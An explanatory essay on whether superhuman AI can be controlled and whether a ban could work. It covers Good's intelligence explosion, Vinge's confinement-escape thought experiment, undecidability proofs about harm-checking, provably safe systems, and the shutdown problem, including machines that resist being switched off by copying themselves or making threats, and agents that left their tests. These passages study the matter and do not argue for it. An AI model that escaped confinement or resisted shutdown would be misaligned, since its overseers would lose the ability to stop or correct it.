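# Whether machines more capable than humans can be controlled, and whether regulation could prevent their development

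## The argument that superhuman machines will come and cannot be banned

Superintelligence usually means a machine that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but mathematicians have discussed the prospect since the first electronic computers. From early on, the discussion included worries that humans might be unable to control such a machine and that they might be unable to stop one another from building it. Both worries are part of an old argument against any ban, which is that machines will surpass human ability, humans may not be able to control them, and a ban would fail because any state that obeyed it would fall behind its military rivals.

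Control of a machine means that humans can direct, correct and stop it, whatever it would otherwise do. Alignment means making the machine's own goals agree with what its makers or users want. Either would keep harm low even if the other failed. One way to keep control is confinement, which means limiting what the machine can reach or affect, for example by cutting its network connection.

Governments can regulate superhuman machines or prohibit them. Regulation sets conditions for building or using a machine, such as requiring developers to test a system before release, while prohibition makes it illegal to build one at all. The argument is mainly about prohibition, because a ban requires a state to go without the technology, which testing and licensing its own companies does not.

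### From Good to Vinge

Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, described how this could happen in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could set a sufficiently good machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, an early statement of the alignment problem.

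Later writers quote the version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The resulting rapid growth in ability is known as the intelligence explosion. Good welcomed it, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

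Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Humans would therefore learn the method of control from the machine rather than work it out themselves. This is circular, because they could trust the machine to give honest instructions only if it was already docile.

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, accepted Good's mechanism but did not share his optimism. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, used the word Singularity for the moment when intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress and the old models of human affairs stop working. Vinge thought that people could no more use a machine of the kind Good described as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as theirs.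 The last part of the argument comes from John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) argued that no state could risk accepting a ban, and that inspectors could not verify that others were complying.

1. A machine more intelligent than any human is possible.
2. If it is possible, someone will build it. Vinge held that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and feared it.
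3. Once machines design machines, their ability grows faster than humans can adjust. Vinge thought that the human era might be over a month or two after the event, or a day or two.
4. Confinement will not hold such a machine.
5. Rules built into the machine will not hold it either. Any rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted version, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design.
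6. A ban only ensures that someone else gets the machine first.
7. Nobody could check whether others were keeping a ban, since research into AI needs so little equipment that it "can be done in a garage", in McGinnis's phrase.

Vinge supported the claim about confinement with a thought experiment. A person is locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly, so one week outside gives the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He called an advantage in speed alone "weak superhumanity" and expected strong superhumanity to differ more deeply from human thought. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

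The dog example weakens the prisoner example, though. If speed alone adds so little, thinking faster may not help the prisoner escape. The better reason to doubt confinement is that the owners want to use the machine, and each answer they act on lets it affect the outside world. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist Vinge was arguing against, thought that people could examine a confined machine's results and then use them safely. Computer scientists have since proved a limit on how much of that examination a program could do.

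Vinge's claim about built-in rules depends on whether the rules make a machine slower or less capable. If they do, rivals who leave them out gain an advantage. But buyers may also pay more for a machine that does as it is told, in which case competition favors obedience. McGinnis was more optimistic. He argued that evolution made animals put their own welfare first, and that since AI will not be the direct product of evolution, there is no reason to expect it to seek power. He thought AI was more likely to be indifferent to human welfare, which programmers could fix by making it weigh human values. He allowed for exceptions, such as a machine bred in a tournament where versions advance by defeating others, or a will to power that emerges unplanned from some line of research. Both positions are conjecture, since neither man had such a machine to examine.

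### Joy's proposal and the answers to it

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted the danger but rejected the conclusion that nothing could be done. His essay in the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), quotes a passage in which people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the results are better. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Confining the machines would not prevent this outcome, since people themselves connect them to everything they depend on. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. He thought Kaczynski was criminally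 insane but that his reasoning deserved an answer.

Joy was concerned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. All three could produce things that copy themselves, and they were within reach of small groups because they required knowledge more than rare materials or large plants. He considered defensive shields and settlement beyond Earth, but found neither workable in time. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

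Joy knew that the new technologies were a harder case than nuclear weapons. In 1945 military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable, and a bomb test left radioactivity that others could measure. The new technologies had no such division between uses. Joy wrote that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that parties to an agreement are keeping it. He proposed inspection on an unprecedented scale, both online and at physical sites, along with new protection for trade secrets and an oath for scientists modeled on the Hippocratic oath. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun.

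Kurzweil replied within months, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), that the developments were inevitable and should be met with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In the terms above, he accepted regulation but rejected prohibition.

McGinnis gave the fullest reply. He argued that a ban by the United States alone would give rogue nations a greater incentive to develop AI. A global agreement would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, such as Iran and North Korea, and would be far harder to verify. Advanced AI can be reached by many routes, and institutions no richer than colleges were doing the research, whereas a nuclear bomb uses few technologies and takes infrastructure and money that most groups other than states lack. He doubted that a government could enforce such a ban even on its own residents. He also argued that many scientists would refuse the oath because they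 did not share Joy's fears, and that many governments would not let their scientists honour it. Private industry would pay people to ignore it. Scientists who meant to keep it would not know how, since nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

McGinnis claimed only that prohibitions were certain to fail "at least under current technology and current geopolitics", and both have changed since 2010. His garage example has held up least well, because training the most capable models now takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which a proposed treaty against superintelligence relies on being able to trace. His use of the nuclear case is also open to question. Iran and North Korea show that an agreement leaves holdouts, but most states have no bomb. By contrast, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the course of AI, lists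 nuclear non-proliferation among the impressive things on which the world has coordinated. The two readings are compatible, because a treaty can keep a weapon from most states without keeping it from all. How much that matters depends on what one holdout can do with the weapon.

McGinnis and Vinge both think a ban would fail, but they disagree about how bad that would be. McGinnis called the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown. He wanted the United States to fund research into "friendly AI", systems that will not use their autonomy to harm people. Panels of scientists would award the grants, as the National Institutes of Health do in medicine. His case against a ban therefore relies on his confidence that the machines can be controlled. Someone who lacks that confidence may still think a ban unenforceable, but would not find the alternative reassuring.

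Good eventually came to this view. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes a biographical note he found among Good's papers, written in 1998 for an award ceremony but not read out there. Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that humans could not prevent the machines from taking over. He gave no further argument, so the note adds little evidence, but it shows that rivalry between states led him to fear the intelligence explosion he had proposed.

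Since then, people have made the argument about companies as well as armies. Grace reports a version from the writer Scott Alexander, in which efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would build superhuman machines first.

### Possible, and therefore certain?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". This combines a claim about nature, that the Singularity is possible, with a claim about people, that they will bring it about if it is, and each needs its own support.

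Vinge acknowledged that superhuman machines might prove impossible to build. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the practicality of thinking machines, and nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority conjectured that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If that second minority, Penrose or Searle was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off early in the 2000s and no runaway growth in machine intelligence to follow. Computing power kept growing. McGinnis also set out the conditions that must hold: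 thinking does not depend on a particular material, hardware will become powerful enough, and programmers will find the software. He called the prospect "quite plausible" but did not claim to have proved it.

The claim about people is weaker. A machine gets built only if someone expects to gain from it, has the means to build it, and is not stopped by anyone with the power to do so. Vinge argued that people would expect to gain from superhuman machines and assumed that the other conditions would follow. Grace objects that the prospect of gain is often not enough. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould on bacteria in 1928. Around 1930, about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness, but nobody made a serious effort to turn his discovery into a drug until 1939. She suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any economic pressure as irresistible and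 to dismiss any delay that cannot last forever.

Her second objection is that a superintelligence that would probably destroy the world when its owner asked it to do something would have no value to the owner, so there would be no economic incentive to build it. People might still build it by mistake, because they disbelieved the warning, or because they cared more about a chance of scientific success than about later harm. Such errors and gambles are likely in a field where experts disagree about the danger, but information can change them, and Vinge's argument requires the building of these machines to be close to inevitable.

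His formula also includes no date. A ban that lasted fifty years and then collapsed would be consistent with it, yet would matter a great deal to people living in that period.

### The dates

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years predicting such machines within the next thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

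The earlier date has held. The later one is a little over four years away, and the evidence from 2026 does not settle whether it will hold. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May a newer model had reached at least 16 hours, though METR calls its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. Scores on puzzles have risen even faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that humans can solve completely, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September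 the foundation reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up.

None of this is superintelligence, and tests with clear answers overstate what the machines can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This matters for the intelligence explosion, which requires machines that can do research as well as the engineering it involves.

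Forecasts for advanced AI span decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent. His company sells AI systems, so his estimate calls for caution, though he also sees them before outsiders do. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives later median dates, 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, for a system better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming one arrives before 2100. That is a high bar, though still lower than superintelligence. The institute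 has said elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Vinge may still be right about 2030, though most of the surveyed experts think he is wrong. Even a correct date would not prove that superhuman machines were inevitable, because they could arrive by then simply because nobody tried to stop them.

### Cloned humans and edited children

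The direct evidence against inevitability is that people have held back from technologies they could have pursued and had reason to pursue. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases that meet a fairly strict definition: an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but held back out of concern about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. One case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Grace adds an example from medical research: American regulators banned human trials of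 vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Of these, human cloning and heritable gene editing bear most directly on the claim that whatever can happen will. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and a team in Shanghai reported cloned monkeys in January 2018. No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Grace describes the genetic manipulation of humans as economically valuable, likely to make a country more competitive, and barely pursued anywhere, even without explicit coordination between countries. This slightly understates the coordination, because the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids heritable changes to the human genome in the states that ratified it. But China and the United States are not parties, and neither turned the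 technology into a national programme.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the restraint. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born from them. A third child followed from another pregnancy. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and the Chinese authorities stopped his work. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

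Both sides can cite this episode. A small team did what nearly everyone in the field had agreed not to do, much as one would expect from the argument about garages. But the breach led to punishment and a stricter law, and restraint survived, even in a country that, by McGinnis's reasoning, would be expected to press its advantage.

The ban on editing embryos survived partly because the violation was small. The three edited children gave no one an advantage over their rivals. If the intelligence explosion is real, one violation could be enough to cause it, so a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every violation, which the embryo ban failed to do. If machine ability grows more gradually, a ban on AI might also survive a violation that is discovered late and punished with prison. Whether one machine would lead to runaway growth therefore matters both to the argument against a ban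 and to the argument that such machines should be feared.

The military difference between cloning and computing is larger. A cloned or edited child takes some twenty years to grow up and gives an army no advantage in battle, whereas computing has been useful to armies immediately. McGinnis pointed out that the United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. Vinge's argument rests on competition, and cloning involved hardly any. Grace's list does include nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but she adds that these may simply not be useful, and giving up a weapon nobody wants doesn't show that competition can be resisted. Other lists of this kind raise the same doubt, since a technology can stall because it worked badly or cost too much, and a later observer can mistake that for self-denial. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a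 surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt after many had thought them inevitable, but how much each one shows about restraint depends on how promising it really was.

Superintelligence looks easier to resist than cloning in one respect. The AI Impacts definition covers harms to others, and people held back from cloning to protect children and uphold moral rules. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the people who built it and their own state, which would give leaders a selfish reason for restraint if they believed control would fail. Joy and McGinnis disagree mostly about whether it would fail, so evidence about control is also evidence about whether states would ever accept a prohibition.

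Limits on cloning and gene editing show that people do not always build whatever they can, but it could still be true that states build whatever their military rivals might build first.

### The evidence on the other steps

| Step in the argument | Case that tests it |
|---|---|
| Confinement will not hold a superintelligence | A mathematical proof about certifying machines as safe; the AI agents that left their tests in 2026 |
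| Control depends on a docile machine | A game in which a machine can let a human switch it off or prevent it |
| Humans will need a stronger machine's help to control it | Experiments in which weaker supervisors train or judge stronger models |
| Competition favours the less restricted machine | A model of a race in which caution costs speed |
| A ban only lets someone else get there first | The treaties on nuclear tests and biological weapons; the dealings of the United States and China over AI |
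| Nobody could check a ban | A draft treaty against superintelligence that relies on counting chips |

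## A proof that no program can certify every machine as safe

Drexler proposed that people examine a confined machine's results before using them. A superintelligence would produce more than people could read, so they would need a program to do much of the work. Ideally, that program would take any machine's code and the situation the machine was about to face, and always answer correctly whether running it would harm anyone. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that nobody can write such a program. Their argument, first posted as a preprint in 2016, builds on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936 about programs that never finish.

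### The halting problem

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. Depending on that symbol and its current state, it writes a symbol, moves one place left or right, and changes state. A universal machine is a Turing machine that takes a description of any other Turing machine and its input, and produces the same result that machine would. An ordinary computer is universal, apart from its limited memory. Since programs are text, a program can take another program, or even a copy of itself, as input.

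Some programs finish and some run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that starts at zero and keeps adding one until it reaches a negative number never does. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

Suppose someone had written a program `halts(p, x)` that always gave the right answer, in finite time, about program `p` on input `x`. They could then write this:

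```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop_forever()
    else:
        stop()
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` outputs that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` outputs that it will run forever. The output is wrong in both cases, so a program that is always right about halting cannot exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, where D can include the state of the world. They show that this function cannot exist:

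1. Take any program T and any input I. T only computes and has no connection to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an instruction called HarmHumans.
3. HaltHarm does harm if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. Ask the harm-checker about HaltHarm. A correct answer also reveals whether T halts on I.
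5. T and I could be anything, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To apply this to superintelligence, the paper also assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal machine and that its programming language contains at least one instruction that harms humans. Predicting the superintelligent machine's behaviour would then include predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

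The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the exact form of the result.

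The proof uses the same trick. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and choose a program S that has it. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then behaves like S. The new program has the property exactly when T halts on I, so a general test for the property would solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with an S that lacks it.

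Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it is built or how it runs. For example, it is possible to check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem loosely, as if it covered every property of a machine, and conclude that there can be no general test for whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this. Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on speed, since a chatbot that took a year over each reply would hardly seem intelligent, and two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds. Containment may also depend on how a program runs, because a program could write a dangerous secret into its memory, where an observer might read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Rice's theorem therefore does not settle whether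 there can be a general test for intelligence or containment. But Fox accepts that harm is undecidable when defined by outputs alone, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, so their central proof still holds.

### What the proof leaves possible

The exact result is that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will do harm. The headline of the press release, the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, claims much more. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected to such readings in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They compared the result to a familiar fact about mathematics: no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. In the same way, people can prove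 things about a particular program, such as this one, which sets the power of a heater:

```
def heater(reading):
    power = model(reading)
    return min(max(power, 0), 100)
```

Suppose the safety rule requires the power to stay between 0 and 100 watts. The last line changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 100 to 100. As long as `model` finishes and returns a number, the rule holds for every possible reading. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a harm-checker must simulate the program it is judging, but this proof doesn't require simulating `model` or knowing what it does.

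Other programs resist proof:

```
def search():
    for proof in all_proofs_from_the_axioms():
        if ends_in_contradiction(proof):
            harm_humans()
```

This program works through every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and does harm if it finds a contradiction. It is therefore safe if the axioms are consistent, as mathematicians are confident they are. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so if these axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the program safe. Stronger axioms could prove it safe, but someone could write a similar program that searches proofs from those axioms. CSER point out that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and that engineers almost never need to worry about one.

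A checker can also refuse to run anything it cannot prove safe. It would reject `search` along with many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the paper's definition of containment requires letting every harmless program run. In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues add that practical checkers will have an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". But all of those errors can be false alarms, which make the checker less useful without making it less safe. How much less useful depends on the checker and the task, and the theorem doesn't quantify it.

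Real computers have limited memory, which makes halting decidable for them. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so if it runs without new input, within 2^M steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. This helps very little in practice, because 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest designing systems so that a check takes something like 2^80 steps, far fewer than the roughly 2^1,000,000 states of one megabit of memory. They also note that the computer doing the check would have to be much bigger than the one it checks, and would need checking itself.

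Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that, among those with the same number of states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. When they published, the busy beaver was known only for machines with fewer than five states, and researchers had not managed to analyze about 40 of the five-state machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Patient work on particular machines succeeded, as CSER's argument would suggest, but the machines were tiny and the work took decades.

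CSER's reply is weaker on the assumption about universal machines. CSER argues that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. But AI agents now routinely write and run code, which is much of what makes them useful. Even for a single program, if it runs whatever code it receives, no procedure can decide for every input whether it will do harm.

A better way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to reject the other half of its assumption, that the machine can carry out the harmful instruction. If the code is confined, in the ordinary sense of running on a computer that cannot affect anything dangerous, the second step of the proof fails. Whether confinement holds depends on the barriers and on the people who use the results, so the theorem neither supports nor refutes Vinge's argument that a clever enough machine would escape.

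### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader claim than Alfonseca and colleagues. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they work on it, but that nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that this one is. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover easier cases. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and that this is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

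Yampolskiy's earlier *On Controllability of AI* (2020) adds that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove it was safe. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant once physicists revised their theories.

A method that controlled the hardest machine would also control easier ones, but failure on the hardest is little evidence that the easier ones can't be controlled. Yampolskiy grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe can be fully verified. The lack of a proof that the problem can be solved is also weak evidence that it can't be. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of.

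That leaves Yampolskiy's demand for certainty. Engineers cannot offer certainty for bridges or aircraft, yet people use both. Yampolskiy replies that people can build a better bridge after one collapses, but humanity will get only one chance at the worst case. This is a good reason to insist on a very low risk. But insisting on zero risk makes sense only if going without the machine is safe, and anyone who expects a ban to leave the machine in a military rival's hands would deny that.

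### Programs that come with proofs

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the strongest means humans have of controlling superintelligence, because no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. In their scheme, people write down the requirements for a program, with help from AI. An AI system then writes the program and a proof that it meets them. A simple checker, which the AI is not allowed to write, tests the proof, and computer chips run only programs that have a valid proof.

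The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet the proof checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines long. Good hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it, which is circular if they have to trust the machine, but they could check its proof instead. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle either, because the chips can reject every program that arrives without a proof.

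Programmers have already proved that some software has the properties they want. They wrote a small operating-system core called seL4 together with such proofs, which took enormous effort. AI systems have become much better at finding formal proofs since 2023, so the effort is less of an obstacle than it was. Writing the requirements is harder. It is fairly easy to express in mathematics that nobody may access a computer without valid credentials, but Tegmark and Omohundro set aside the question of how to express that a machine must not drive humanity extinct.

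Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, deal with this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by dividing the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They think testing alone cannot give this assurance. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

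They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge engineers had good models of loads and materials, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond to an AI system's output.

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (August 2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very difficult to get data accurate enough for strong guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to run only jobs that come with a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about biology would need something like a thousand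 years of progress in the field. He welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro accepts most of these points but still thinks the approach is worthwhile, because both the adversaries and the mathematical abilities of AI systems will grow over the next decade. Better mathematics would answer the complaints about effort but could not supply the missing measurements.

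Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that their approach is the only way to control such machines. They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must be possible to violate, and a powerful adversary may find out how. This logic is correct if proofs can be any length, but a safe system's shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a weakness exists.

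### Proofs about learned networks

The most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Melo and colleagues point out that a standard network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. Someone could therefore, in principle, prove how even a very large network behaves by running it on all 2^L possible inputs, where L is the length of the input in bits. In practice this is infeasible, because an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values.

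A usable proof therefore has to exploit some structure in the network. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for such a proof, and expect that provable systems will generally not be neural networks. They want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark describes a small success in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team used an automated method to turn a network that had learned to add into a Python program that did the same. They then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

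Good medical advice has no short, exact definition, as addition does. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that rewriting a network need not reduce its performance, because a network's power comes from how it learns, not how it runs. This is plausible if the network has learned a compact algorithm. If it has learned millions of loosely related facts and exceptions, a faithful rewrite might be as large and hard to understand as the original. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that the rewriting might require an AI as capable as the one they want to make safe.

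Melo and colleagues suggest an easier method, which works like the last line of the heater program. A judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge no matter how large or obscure the network is. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and nobody knows how to write one that recognises harm in arbitrary text or code. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time, while an agent runs its network repeatedly and may do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. Melo and colleagues would force the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They say this makes it possible in principle to decide whether the agent is safe, but does not make it safe.

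In a June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can decide, for every self-modifying machine, whether a safe version will still be safe after its next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the rule the machine uses to rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certificates are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that using one general AI to supervise another only shifts the problem to the supervisor.

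Changing a system does not always invalidate a proof that it is safe. A program that rewrites itself every midnight to print the new date keeps changing its behaviour, but one short proof covers every version. Designers could also require a new proof before any change takes effect. This is difficult in practice for neural networks, because further training can alter billions of numbers at once, and a proof that depended on the old numbers no longer applies.

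A proof that a large network will never cause harm is therefore not in sight, mainly because nobody can yet state precisely what it would have to prove, but also because of the network's size. Proofs about the software around a network are more realistic. Limits on which files an agent can open and which computers it can contact can be stated exactly, and proofs of them need not depend on what the network has learned. Such proofs would strengthen confinement, which failed in several tests of AI agents in 2026.

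Tegmark proposes that general AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. A developer who supplied the bounds could go ahead, so this is formally regulation. But as long as nobody can supply them for a large network, the law would in effect ban such systems, and states would have the same reasons to fear that their rivals would not comply.

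## Whether a machine would let itself be switched off

Even if nobody can prove a machine safe, people may still hope to switch it off when it goes wrong. In 1951, Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This safeguard works only if the machine leaves the switch usable. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley lists ways a capable machine could avoid being switched off, such as copying itself to other servers, making threats, or blocking access to its power source.

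Whether a machine would let itself be switched off depends on what it wants. Researchers who say a machine "wants" or "prefers" something mean only that it acts as if it had a goal, or reliably picks one option over another.

### Why almost any goal favours survival

The usual argument that a machine would resist being switched off comes from *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Its example is a chess-playing robot. Nobody gives the robot an instinct for survival, but it can't win games once it is off, so if it is good at finding ways to win, it will find that it should stay on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro called such tendencies drives, and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom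 argued more generally that some intermediate aims, including staying in existence, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, disagreed. According to the online magazine Inverse, he told an audience at New York University that machines have no instinct for self-preservation and so won't care about being switched off. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such an instinct, since the chess robot protects itself only so that it can keep playing chess. The argument assumes only that the machine knows people can switch it off and is able to try to prevent it.

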